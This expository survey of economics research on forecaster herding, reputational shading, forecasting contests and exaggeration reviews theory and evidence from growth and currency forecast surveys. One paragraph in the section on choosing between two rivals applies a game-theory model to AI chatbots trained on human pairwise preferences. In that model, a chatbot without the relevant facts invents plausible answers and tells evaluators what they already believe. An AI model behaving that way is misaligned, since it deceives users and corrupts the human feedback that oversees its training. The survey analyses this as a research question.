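Ottaviani and Sørensen found that with independent yes-or-no signals, herding to protect a reputation works in exactly the same way as a cascade, in which people copy earlier decisions for the information they contain. The two can lead to different decisions when the possible gain and loss differ in size. If a project with even odds earns $1.5 million or loses $1 million, an owner whose bad signal conflicts with an earlier decision to invest will still invest, because the possible gain is larger. A manager judged only on being right is indifferent and may follow the bad signal, so a concern for reputation can sometimes preserve information that an owner would ignore.

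In practice, researchers rarely know the signals. Devenow and Welch describe a study which found that New England banks waited many quarters to set aside more money for bad loans, despite mounting losses. When one bank did so, almost all the others followed immediately. They may have been waiting until they could admit their losses together, or they may have learned something about local borrowers from the first bank. Devenow and Welch use the episode to illustrate reputational herding and also list it among the things cascades may help explain.

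Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, ran a laboratory market in which some investors had employers who set their wages after watching how they invested. A sizable fraction of investors followed an established trend even without this reputational incentive, and adding it did not seem to create much more herding. Copying alone is therefore weak evidence of concern for reputation. The experiment does not rule out a stronger effect in real careers, where more is at stake.

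To test why forecasters copy, researchers could show them earlier forecasts but keep their own forecasts anonymous. This would remove only the reputational motive for copying, since forecasters could still learn from the earlier forecasts. Hiding the earlier forecasts would prevent copying for either reason, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two.

In 1993, the deliberations of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, stopped being secret. Members could already hear one another, so the change mainly affected what outsiders could learn about them. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used computer analysis of the members' language and found evidence of more conformity but also more discipline, which seemed to be the larger effect. Iaryczower, Lopez-Moctezuma and Moscariello estimated that the benefits of members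 wanting to appear competent and unbiased outweighed the harm from conformity and related distortions. These results concern policymakers rather than professional forecasters, but they suggest that making people answerable for their views can improve them even if it also encourages some herding.

In an information cascade, a forecaster's reputation matters only if it reflects better information. Reputational models give reputation a role of its own, but they differ on whether it increases or reduces herding. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a mistake. Devenow and Welch report a study of investment newsletters in which those with high reputations but low ability were more likely to follow the market leader, Value Line. A finding that beginners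 herd more would not settle how reputation affects herding, because beginners may simply know less. Researchers who use analysts' careers to study this need to compare people who are equally well informed but have different amounts to lose.

Forecasters who herd to learn from rivals should herd less when they have all read the same reports, because they learn little from a rival's forecast. Those who herd to protect their reputations should herd more, because the audience expects smart people with the same information to agree, which makes blame easier to share. Yan used this difference to distinguish the two kinds of herding and found results among stock analysts broadly consistent with the reputational kind.

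If researchers assigned the speaking order at random, they could tell whether people copy earlier speakers but not why, because both theories predict that early speakers influence later ones. In the 1992 cascade model, if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else follows. Later speakers do better if the first speaker is slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second speaker will then still use private information.

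In *Information aggregation in debate* (2001), Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that letting junior people speak first is not always the best order when speakers want to look well informed. They also found that a committee of more able experts can herd more and reach a worse decision. Changing the speaking order can draw out more of the experts' information, but not all of it.

### Counting experts who agree

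Suppose two managers have both invested, and an outsider wants to know how likely the project is to succeed. In the original example, with even odds beforehand, the answer depends on how the second manager decided:

| Second manager's behaviour | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Copied the first manager | 65% |
| Followed a private signal, and smart managers' signals are correlated | 74% |
| Followed a private signal, and all signals are independent | 78% |

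Someone who counts two managers' choices as independent votes is too confident if the managers share sources, and more so if one copied the other. The error grows as more people choose in turn. In the 1992 cascade model, when each private signal is right 65% of the time, a cascade of a hundred people is right only 69% of the time. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' review, however many people have chosen in settings like this one, their choices convey less information than two of the strongest private signals anyone could receive.

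A secret ballot would correct the count only if the experts were copying others to protect their reputations. In a cascade, it would be better to ask for their forecasts before they hear from each other, or to ask afterwards what their own evidence suggests.

Asking people how confident they are would also help. Eyster and Rabin point out that if fully rational people herd on the wrong answer 40% of the time, their average confidence cannot exceed 60%. The hundred people in the cascade should therefore say they are about 69% sure on average, even though they all agree. If they say 99%, either they have much better evidence than the model assumes or they have made the outsider's mistake of treating one another's answers as independent.

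## When does an extreme forecast pay?

Shading and copying both keep forecasts close together, but some rewards spread them out. If the closest forecast wins a prize, choosing a number that few others choose means sharing the prize with fewer people. Forecasters who know they are good can also show it with bold forecasts. When an audience must choose between two rivals, it may do well to favour the more extreme one, and the better-informed rival then need not exaggerate.

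### Sharing a prize

The *Wall Street Journal* runs a forecasting survey twice a year and typically rewards the most accurate economist with an article. American students compete in the National Collegiate Weather Forecasting Contest, and companies such as Corning have run contests to collect information from experts. Forecasters have a reason to care about their rank because people find it easier to remember who came first than how large everyone's errors were. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a fully attentive audience would look at those errors and not need rankings.

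Their model of a contest keeps the prior and the private signals of the growth example. A very large number of forecasters publish simultaneously, and whoever comes closest to the outcome wins. With so many entrants, some of them will hit any growth figure exactly. A forecaster therefore wins only by being exactly right, and then splits the prize with everyone else who was. The expected prize from publishing a forecast c after seeing a signal s is proportional to

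q(c | s) / g(c | c)

Here q(c | s) measures how likely the forecaster considers growth of c, and g(c | c) measures how many rivals publish c when growth turns out to be c.

In this example, the forecaster has a prior of 2%, an equally precise signal of 4% and an honest forecast of 3%, and all the rivals are honest. The table compares each possible forecast with the honest one.

| Published forecast | Chance of being exactly right | Number of winners sharing the prize | Expected prize |
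|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37% | 165% | 22% |
| 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.1% | 99% | 90% | 110% |
| 3.5% | 78% | 54% | 146% |
| 4% | 37% | 22% | 165% |
| 4.5% | 11% | 7% | 146% |

Moving from 3% to 3.1% lowers the chance of winning by only 1%, because 3% is the peak of the forecaster's bell curve and the curve is almost flat there. The same step cuts the number of people who would share the prize by 10%. Honest rivals give the prior half the weight in their forecasts, so they cluster near 2%, and fewer of them are right when growth ends up further from 2%.

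This forecaster does best against honest rivals by publishing the raw signal, 4%. If signals were only half as precise as the prior, no forecast would be best, because a more extreme one would always have a higher expected prize.

The exaggeration comes from the contest's rule, which splits a fixed prize among those who were right. Rivalry alone does not produce it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of research on expert advice, describes a version of the reputational model in which forecasters care how their reputations compare with those of their rivals. If their signals are independent, they behave exactly as they would if they cared only about their own reputations, because the audience can't learn about one forecaster's talent from another's forecast.

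### How far the exaggeration goes

The rivals have the same incentive, so they will not stay honest. If they all published their raw signals, their forecasts would centre on the true growth figure, and the same number of them would win whatever that figure was. A forecaster would then gain nothing by avoiding the crowd and would do best to publish the honest forecast of 3%.

The equilibrium lies between these cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters put this weight on their signals:

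C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

When the prior and the signal are equally precise, C is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecast. The forecaster with the 4% signal publishes 2% + 0.618 × 2%, or about 3.24%. Given how the rivals now forecast, publishing 3% would lower the expected prize by about 4%, and publishing 4% would lower it by 38%.

Poorly informed forecasters exaggerate more in this example. If everyone's signals are three times as precise as the prior, a 4% signal leads to a forecast of 3.58% instead of 3.5%. If the signals are only a third as precise as the prior, the same signal leads to a forecast of 2.87% instead of 2.5%.

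Shading a forecast is self-defeating once the audience expects it, but exaggerating in a contest is not, because the organisers pay according to the published number, whatever anyone infers from it. The contest distorts the forecasts without destroying information, since a reader who knows the rule can still work out from a published 3.24% that the signal was 4%.

Even a reader who takes the forecasts at face value loses little accuracy. The average squared error of one forecast across all possible signals rises from 0.50 to 0.53. It was 0.63 with shading and 0.68 when forecasters revealed only "above" or "below".

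The contest makes the consensus more accurate. If growth will be 4%, a large group of contestants averages 3.24%, which is closer than the 3% that honest forecasters would average. Over many years, the squared error of a large group's consensus would average 0.25 with honest forecasts and 0.15 in the contest. Marinovic and colleagues similarly say that committing to judge forecasters only on relative performance may produce more informative forecasts. They also cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition in Plymouth to guess an ox's weight, where the median guess was within 1% of the true weight, although nobody knows whether the contestants exaggerated.

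### Forecasters who all know the same things

Forecasters may make different predictions even if none of them has private information. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assumed that forecasters talk to one another so much that they all hold the same beliefs about next year's economy. In their model, forecasts have two kinds of customer: intensive users, who closely monitor each forecaster's accuracy, and occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time.

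In equilibrium, the distribution of forecasts matches the true probability distribution of the outcome. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of one point, which gives it a 16% chance of exceeding 3%. Then 16% of forecasters will publish numbers above 3%. If only 10% did, they would share a 16% chance of the prize, and others would gain by joining them. If 25% did, some would gain by moving back toward the middle.

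As signals become worthless, Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest approaches the same result. Forecasters reduce the weight on their signals more slowly than the signals lose value, so the published forecasts end up as widely spread as growth itself. Both models resemble Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, in which shops choose locations along a street and customers go to the nearest one. A shop with too many neighbours does badly, even if most of the customers live there.

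This behaviour doubles the average squared error of individual forecasts. The error would be 1 if every forecaster published 2%, but it is 2 when they spread out to match the distribution. A reader cannot correct for the distortion, because the forecaster who publishes 4% knows no more than the one who publishes 1%. But the consensus is still 2%, and the spread of the forecasts happens to match everyone's uncertainty exactly.

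An earlier version of the paper, Bennett, Geoum and Laster's *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, described the same conflict in terms of wages. Firms pay forecasters for accuracy and for the publicity that a correct forecast brings. If some forecasters' wages depend more on publicity, those forecasters publish the numbers furthest from the consensus. Researchers can look for this pattern because they can often observe a forecaster's employer, even though they cannot observe the forecaster's beliefs.

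### Contests with few entrants

These results assume many rivals. If there were only two forecasters with the same information, both would publish the middle of the distribution, because one who moved away while the other stayed there would win less than half the time.

Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a 1980 analysis by Steele and Zidek of a contest in which two people guess in turn and the second has a clear advantage. Suppose the first forecaster honestly publishes 3%, which reveals a signal of 4%, and the second has an equally precise signal of 4.2%. The second forecaster's honest estimate is the average of the prior and the two signals, or 3.4%. Publishing that estimate would give the second forecaster a 64% chance of winning, because growth would have to exceed 3.2%. Publishing 3.01% instead would raise the chance to 75%, because growth would only have to exceed 3.005%.

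The second forecaster therefore chooses a forecast close to the first, which an outsider could easily mistake for copying. If many entrants were already spread along the line, a forecast close to one rival's would also be close to another's, and most of the advantage would disappear. So a contest can produce either crowding or exaggeration, depending on how many people enter and who has already given a forecast.

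### Competing with probabilities

An extreme probability forecast is one close to 0% or 100%. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that rewards forecasters so that they do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. One such rule penalises the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that forecasters who are paid by a proper scoring rule but also want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1.

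Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance. If both say 70%, they tie. If one says 71% instead, their expected penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.2101, but they beat the other whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The other then has a reason to say 72%. The forecasts keep rising until the extra penalty outweighs the benefit of winning. If only winning matters, both forecasters end up at 100%.

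Exaggeration can make good forecasters look overconfident. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If well-calibrated forecasters publish 80% whenever they believe 70%, the events they call 80% likely will happen only 70% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision maker who understands the exaggeration can correct for it and remain well calibrated. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, they propose scoring the forecasters jointly, with a rule based on sharing business between them, so that honest reporting is again each forecaster's best strategy.

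Exaggerating toward 0 or 1 can bring a forecaster closer to the crowd. Suppose a rival is certain to publish 20% and a forecaster believes 30%. By the forecaster's own estimate, any number above 20% has a 30% chance of beating the rival, because it wins if the event happens, and any number below 20% has a 70% chance. A forecaster who cares enough about winning will therefore publish 19%, which adds only 0.0121 to the expected penalty. When most people think an event is unlikely, competition can thus lead someone who is more worried than the crowd to sound less worried.

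### When forecasters also have a reputation to protect

To combine the contest with the reputational motive, Marinovic and colleagues multiplied the two payoffs:

U = u_r^δ × u_c^(1 − δ)

The first payoff, u_r, falls as the gap widens between the outcome and the signal that the audience infers. The second, u_c, is the expected prize in the contest. The strength of the reputational motive relative to the contest is θ = δ/(1 − δ), and in equilibrium the weight on the signal is

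α(θ) = [√(τ(4ν + τ) − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ] / (2ν)

Setting θ to zero leaves the pure contest and gives the same weight as Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula. (One sentence in the chapter has this the wrong way round and labels θ = 0 as the reputational case.) With equal precisions, the formula simplifies to (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2, and the forecaster with a 4% signal behaves as follows:

| θ | Share of the weight on reputation (δ) | Weight on the signal | Published forecast |
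|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.62 | 3.24% |
| 1/8 | 11% | 0.56 | 3.12% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.50 | 3.00% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 0.37 | 2.73% |
| 3/4 | 43% | 0.21 | 2.41% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 0.05 | 2.10% |

The forecaster is honest only at θ = 1/4, where the incentive to shade happens to cancel the incentive to exaggerate exactly. In general, the two cancel at θ = τν/(2(τ + ν)), so if the quality of public information changed, a forecaster who had been honest would start to shade or exaggerate, even with the same motives.

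The weight on the signal falls faster as θ rises. Raising θ from 0 to 1/4 lowers the weight by 0.12, while raising it from 3/4 to 1 lowers the weight by 0.21, to zero. When θ is 1 or more, no equilibrium of this kind exists, and forecasts become coarse, as they do when reputation is the only motive.

Inferring signals from forecasts becomes difficult in practice well before θ reaches 1. At θ = 0.95, a signal of 3% leads to a forecast of 2.05%, and a signal of 4% leads to one of 2.10%. If forecasters rounded to the nearest quarter of a point, the two forecasts would be identical.

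The limit is τ(τ + ν)/(2ν), so it depends heavily on how much the forecasters know. If τ and ν both start at 1, tripling the precision of the signal raises the limit from 1 to 6, while tripling the precision of the prior lowers it to 2/3. Well-informed forecasters can therefore care a great deal about their reputations and still publish forecasts that reveal what they know.

Gemmi and Valchev (2021), in *Public Information and Survey Expectations*, also model forecasters who gain by differing from one another. They use the model to explain why individual forecasts respond too much to private information and too little to public information.

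### Boldness as a sign of ability

Forecasters who know how talented they are have a motive to exaggerate even without a contest. Suppose half of all forecasters are able, with signals three times as precise as the prior, and half are weak, with signals a third as precise as the prior. An able forecaster's honest forecast will be more than a point away from the prior about 25% of the time, compared with 5% for a weak forecaster, so 85% of such forecasts come from able forecasters. An audience that expects honesty therefore has good reason to be impressed by a forecast of 3.5% or 0.5%, long before anyone knows the growth figure. This gives weak forecasters a reason to publish bold numbers too, and able ones a reason to go further still to set themselves apart.

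The outcome will eventually expose some of these forecasts, so forecasters have competing motives to shade and to exaggerate. Marinovic and colleagues argue that the balance depends on how much the public already knows. In the example, able forecasters' honest forecasts have three times the variance of weak forecasters' honest forecasts. If the prior were ten times less precise, the ratio would be only 1.3, because everyone's forecasts would vary widely. Boldness would then reveal little about ability, and forecasters would lean toward the middle. If the prior were ten times more precise, the ratio would be about seven, and forecasters would have much more to gain from a bold number.

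Experts who do not know their own ability may be unable to say anything credible when the public is already nearly sure of the answer. The opposite is true of experts who know their ability. They have the most to gain from disagreeing with such a public, because few weak forecasters would honestly do so.

Neither result needs its assumptions to hold exactly. According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters still shade their forecasts if they know only a little about their own ability, and the incentive to exaggerate seems to remain if the audience learns only a little about the outcome. Real forecasters who know something about their ability and face audiences who learn most of the outcome fall between these two cases, and theory alone does not settle whether they will shade or exaggerate.

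Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe a 2001 model by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, in which forecasters know something about their own ability and the audience evaluates them with a simple statistical technique. These forecasters also have an incentive to exaggerate. An audience that wrongly expects honesty can instead encourage shading, so limited audiences don't all encourage the same distortion.

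Marinovic and colleagues credit Trueman's *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994) with noticing that more extreme predictions indicate more precise information. But the main results of Trueman's model are that stock analysts tend to publish earnings forecasts too close to what people already expected, and to follow forecasts that other analysts have announced. Weak analysts do this to pass for able ones. If able analysts have already published, the easiest way to resemble them is to copy their numbers, so forecasters who know their own ability may still herd.

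### Should the young or the old be bolder?

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, predicted that people exaggerate early on and later become too reluctant to change their minds. They modeled a manager who decides each year how much to invest in the same project. The project's true profitability never changes, and nobody observes it directly. Each year, the manager receives a new private signal about it, and more able managers receive more precise signals. Managers know their own ability and care about both the project's revenue and how able they seem.

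The audience has to judge the manager's ability from the investments. The growth example can illustrate why the audience's judgement changes over time, if the unknown quantity is now a fixed number that the manager re-estimates each year. The table shows the typical size (standard deviation) of an honest manager's revisions, using the same able and weak signals as before.

| Year | Able manager | Weak manager |
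|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 points | 0.50 points |
| 2 | 0.33 points | 0.39 points |
| 3 | 0.21 points | 0.32 points |

In the first year, able managers change their estimates more than weak ones, because their signals deserve more weight. By the second year, able managers already know most of what they will learn, while weak managers are still making large corrections. A manager who wants to seem able therefore makes a big move at the start and small ones afterwards. Valsecchi explains that responding strongly to later information suggests the manager's earlier decisions were wrong. To an outsider, the big early move would look like overconfidence and the small later ones like an unwillingness to abandon a failing plan, although both come from a wish to look competent.

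Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, managers with no private knowledge of their own ability herd, while those who know enough about it go against the crowd, even when this is inefficient. If managers learn how good they are as they work, they should herd early in their careers and go against the crowd later.

The two models disagree because they assume that different things change with age. Prendergast and Stole's managers know their ability from the start and accumulate a record of decisions about one unchanging question. In Avery and Chevalier's model, what changes is how much managers know about their own ability. An economist who forecasts the coming year's growth every January fits the second model better, since last year's forecast does not commit them to a view about this year. Someone who keeps publishing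 estimates of the same unknown quantity fits the first, and may become stubborn whatever they have learned about their own ability.

Age may also matter because, as Marinovic and colleagues suggest, older forecasters worry less about their reputations. In the paper's mixed model, this would lead them to put more weight on their signal. Evidence that older forecasters are bolder would therefore fit both this explanation and the one in which they know their own ability better.

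Whether consistency is a sign of ability depends on how quickly able people learn. Valsecchi describes a 2007 model by Li in which experts know their own ability and receive two signals about the same question, reporting after each. The second signal is better than the first. If able experts' signals improve faster than weak experts' signals, contradicting one's own first report can be a sign of ability. In Prendergast and Stole's model, by contrast, managers avoid large changes because able people's later signals add little to what they already know.

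### Choosing between two rivals

An audience often has to choose whom to follow, hire or believe. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge facing two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a "quack" who knows nothing. Each speaker wants only to be chosen. The judge wants to choose the expert and initially thinks each speaker is equally likely to be the expert.

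In terms of growth forecasts, suppose growth is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 4%. The judge has a private estimate that is off by at most one percentage point in either direction. The two speakers name their figures at the same time. The judge can reject any figure more than a point from the private estimate, because it cannot be right. If this rules out one speaker, the judge knows the other is the expert. If both figures are within a point of the estimate, the judge still has to choose between them.

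If the judge tossed a coin in such cases, the quack would be encouraged to play safe, because a claim of 2% survives the judge's check half the time and a claim of 4% only a quarter of the time. But if quacks always played safe, the judge would learn to distrust safe numbers and always choose the more extreme of two plausible claims. Quacks would then want to make extreme claims.

In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth, and the judge favours the more extreme speaker just enough to leave the quack indifferent between all figures:

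| Quack's claim | Chance the claim survives the check | Chance of being chosen if the judge tosses a coin | Chance of being chosen after surviving, if the judge favours extremes | Overall chance of being chosen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 3% | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 4% | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

The quack picks a growth figure at random, with the same probabilities as actual growth, and so makes extreme claims as often as growth is extreme. Two surviving claims are therefore equally likely to be the expert's, and the judge can favour the more extreme one without choosing a speaker who seems less credible.

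The expert does not exaggerate to win the judge's favour, because the bonus for extreme claims only compensates someone who is guessing. An expert who knows that growth will be 3% is certain to pass the check by saying so, but would pass only half the time by saying 4%. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the bonus never makes up for what the expert loses by making a false report.

The judge identifies the expert with certainty 58% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, so the judge is right 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge could not do better by announcing a different rule in advance or organising a more elaborate debate.

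Honesty survives here but fails in Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputational model because the judge here chooses between the speakers. If the speakers' reward were the judge's opinion of them, two equally credible speakers would receive the same reward, and the quack would return to safe claims. A judge who must pick one of them can break the tie in a way that makes safe claims less attractive. Reputation may therefore distort forecasts less when it matters mainly because someone will later choose between rivals.

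The argument depends on how the judge breaks ties. The judge is indifferent between two surviving claims, so they have no reason to favour extremes by exactly the amount that supports honesty. There are other equilibria, including one in which both speakers' words are meaningless and the judge chooses at random. Hörner and Onuchic show that favouring extremes can support honesty, but not that real audiences will favour them or that honesty will follow if they do. They also use "extreme" to mean only that a claim is less likely in advance to seem plausible to the judge.

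The model's main application is to AI chatbots, which companies train partly by asking people to choose the better of two answers. In the model, a chatbot with access to the relevant facts reports them truthfully, while one without access invents plausible answers. If evaluators chose at random between plausible answers, the chatbot without access would tell them what they were already inclined to believe.

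In several variations of the model, including one in which both speakers have some information but one has more, the expert remains truthful but the quack often becomes more cautious. If growth is usually close to 2%, the quack may avoid the most extreme figures. The same can happen if the judge initially trusts one speaker more. Suppose the judge thinks the first speaker has a 60% chance of being the expert. If that speaker is the quack, they will claim only figures between about 0.7% and 3.3%, while a quack in the second speaker's position will still use the whole range from 0% to 4%. A quack with a good reputation plays safe because the judge already leans toward them and needs only a plausible claim to choose them.

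## Do economic forecasters herd?

Most tests suggest that economic forecasters do not herd. Studies of individual forecasts of growth, inflation and exchange rates have found forecasters exaggerating their differences from the consensus more often than shading their forecasts toward it. Researchers still disagree about whether the exaggeration is deliberate.

### What counts as evidence

Honest forecasters who know little produce tightly bunched forecasts that can turn out to be badly wrong, a pattern people often take as a sign of herding. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Guedj and Bouchaud, who considered small differences between forecasts, combined with widely varying errors, a strong indication of herding. But if a private signal is only a ninth as precise as the prior, an honest forecaster gives it a tenth of the weight. If growth has a variance of 1 around the prior, honest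 forecasts then have a variance of 0.1 and their errors have a variance of 0.9, so the errors vary nine times as much as the forecasts without any herding.

An honest forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, so the variance of the forecast and the variance of the error add up to the variance of growth. Honest forecasts therefore vary less than growth does.

How closely forecasts bunch together also varies with the quality of public information. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts in a *Business Week* survey tended to be more spread out in years when the consensus missed by more. The relationship was weak, but they would expect it from honest forecasters, who rely more on their private signals when public information is poor.

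A better test is whether forecasters' errors are related to their forecasts. If forecasters exaggerate, their high forecasts will tend to be too high and their low ones too low. If they shade, the reverse will be true. To derive the test, suppose a forecaster gives the private signal a weight of α and publishes

f = μ + α(s − μ)

Growth, x, has a variance of 1/ν around the prior μ, and the signal s adds an independent error with a variance of 1/τ. The variance of the forecast is then α²(1/ν + 1/τ), and its covariance with growth is α/ν. Subtracting the second from the first gives the covariance between the forecast and its error:

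cov(f − x, f) = α(1/ν + 1/τ)(α − w), where w = τ / (τ + ν)

Here w is the honest weight. The covariance is zero if the forecaster is honest, positive if α is too large, and negative if it is too small. The table applies this to the forecaster with a prior of 2% and an equally precise signal of 4%, who should expect growth of 3%.

| Published forecast | Weight on the signal | Average error after a 4% signal | Covariance over all signals |
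|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (shading) | 0.25 | 0.5 points too low | −0.125 |
| 3% (honest) | 0.50 | None | 0 |
| 3.24% (contest) | 0.62 | 0.24 points too high | +0.15 |
| 4% (raw signal) | 1.00 | 1 point too high | +1 |

Dividing the covariance by the variance of the forecasts gives 1 − w/α, which is how far a forecast overshoots, on average, for each point it lies above the prior. A forecaster who publishes the raw signal of 4% is two points above the prior and one point too high, so the overshoot is 0.5 per point. This ratio makes studies of different variables easier to compare.

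Researchers have to apply the test to individual forecasts. The consensus of many honest forecasters fails it, because averaging removes the errors in their signals but leaves too much weight on the prior. In the example, the covariance for a large group's consensus is −0.25, so a researcher who tested only the consensus would wrongly conclude that they were shading their forecasts.

Passing the test does not prove honesty either. In the purely reputational equilibrium, forecasters reveal only whether their signal was above or below the prior, yet their errors are still unrelated to their forecasts. The test can detect shading that the audience has not anticipated or that comes from mixed motives, but it cannot detect this greater loss of information.

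### The *Business Week* forecasters

Marinovic and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,318 forecasts of annual US gross national product growth that *Business Week* collected at the end of each year, covering 1972 to 2004. The survey grew from about 20 economists to more than 60 over that period.

Growth had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points over the period, compared with 1.6 for the forecasts. The forecast errors are evidence about herding, but this difference is not. Forecasts and errors had a correlation of 0.41, so high forecasts tended to be too high.

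Marinovic and colleagues estimated the weight on private signals at 0.27, because forecasts for a given year were on average about 0.27 percentage points higher when growth that year turned out one point higher. They attributed the remaining variation in the forecasts to errors in the signals. This implied that the error variance was about 6.5 times the variance of growth, and that an honest forecaster would have given such poor signals a weight of only 0.13.

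By these estimates, a forecast one point above the prior was half a point too high on average. Doubling the honest weight also cancels the benefit of private information, so in the fitted model a typical individual forecast was no more accurate than the prior alone.

Marinovic and colleagues fitted a model that combines a contest with reputation. They estimated that reputation made up about 0.5% of the forecasters' motives, and could not rule out zero. But because the estimated signals are so poor, a share of about 1.3% would have been enough to make the forecasters honest. The estimated weight on their signals was 0.27, compared with 0.32 if they had no concern for reputation. This is closer to a pure contest than to honesty, but it does not show that reputation had no effect.

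The more serious weakness is that the 1,318 forecasts concern only 33 outcomes. If a recession surprises everyone, 40 forecasters make similar mistakes at once, which provides much less evidence than 40 independent mistakes would. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of statistical significance assumes independent data, which is unrealistic for economic growth. They also assume that forecasters follow the same strategy throughout, although a forecaster's strategy may change with their reputation.

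Their method could inflate the estimate if forecasters have different priors. When two economists disagree because they trust different models of the economy, the method treats their disagreement as error in their private signals. This makes the signals look less accurate than they are, so the calculated weight that an honest forecaster would give them is too low.

### Who strays furthest from the consensus?

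If exaggeration is deliberate, it should be most common among forecasters who gain most from attention. Laster and colleagues tested this with twenty years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a survey that publishes forecasters' names. They sorted forecasters into six groups by employer type. Those at banks and industrial corporations, which presumably want accurate numbers for their own decisions, tended to stay closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, deviated most from it.

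Their model predicts this pattern, but distance from the consensus alone doesn't show that forecasters exaggerated. Independent forecasters might have had better private information and honestly given it more weight. Laster and colleagues also report that the consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual, but honest forecasters would produce that result too. In the growth example, the average squared error is 0.5 for an honest individual and 0.25 for a large group's consensus.

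Evidence on accuracy helps separate the two explanations. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, published in 2002, found that as forecasters in the *Business Week* survey grew older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and significantly less accurate. If they had been acting on better information, their accuracy should have improved. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, each additional ten years of experience moved their growth forecasts another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, when growth was often only 2% or 3%.

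The increase in boldness was large among 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, so age was probably not the cause. Lamont's explanation was that "when you own your own firm, you just want publicity more". Competition for attention explains this pattern better than the theory that forecasters become bolder as they learn how good they are, because employees learn that too. But 11 people is a small group, and economists who start firms may be unusually confident.

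A 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann counts against a different strategic explanation. In their model, as Broer and Kohlhas describe it in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (2024), less informed forecasters overreact to their own private information in order to resemble better-informed rivals. This imitation can work only if large forecast changes are a sign of good information. Marinovic and colleagues report that Ehrbeck and Waldmann instead found that the forecasters who changed their forecasts most had the largest errors. Their changes were also positively correlated with their errors, which suggests that they were changing their forecasts too much.

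An audience that knew this would see large changes as a sign of weakness, so forecasters who wanted to look skilled would make smaller ones. The result casts doubt on the idea that forecasters overreact to look well informed. It counts less against the idea that they are competing in a contest, where a forecaster may accept a worse average record for a better chance of an occasional spectacular success.

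### Forecasters outside the American economy

Allayioti and Garratt tested whether forecasters herd, using monthly forecasts of nine major currencies against the dollar, and different tests gave different answers. The data started as early as 1995 for some currencies and ran to the end of 2024 for all. There were typically 40 to 50 forecasters per currency, and most worked for investment banks.

In one group of tests, Allayioti and Garratt checked whether forecasters revised their numbers toward the consensus. They found signs of herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used the previous one. With the current consensus, forecasters can appear to herd when they are only responding to the same news. Suppose everyone forecasts growth of 2%, and then bad news leads everyone to expect 1%. Each forecaster's old number is a point above the current consensus,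 and each has revised it down by a point, so they all appear to have moved toward the crowd. A researcher who used the previous consensus of 2% would see no gap for them to close.

When Allayioti and Garratt looked at forecast errors instead, they found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and exaggeration more often than herding in the rest. Currency forecasters also revised their forecasts too much, mainly at longer horizons. This overreaction was statistically significant for one of the nine currencies at one month, five at three months and all nine at six months. Measures of economic and political uncertainty made little difference to any of these results, although a common view is that people follow others more when they are unsure.

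The European Central Bank's survey of euro-area forecasters is an exception. Broer and Kohlhas found that when these forecasters raised their growth forecasts by a percentage point, growth turned out on average 0.4 points higher than the new forecast. They had revised too little, as they would if they were shading. But the euro-area data start only in 2000, and Broer and Kohlhas consider the estimate very uncertain. For euro-area inflation, they found no clear error in either direction.

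### Strategy or sincere mistakes?

Forecasters who overweight their private information may sincerely believe what they publish. Many economists now treat such overreaction as a fact about how people think, largely because of a 2020 study by Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer. They compared each forecaster's latest revision with the eventual error, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Their test resembles the one described above, but uses the forecaster's own previous forecast in place of the prior. For many variables, forecasters who had raised their forecasts ended up too high.

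Their explanation is that people overestimate the probability of whatever the latest news makes more likely. If a good employment report makes a boom somewhat more likely, for example, forecasters raise their estimate of its probability too much.

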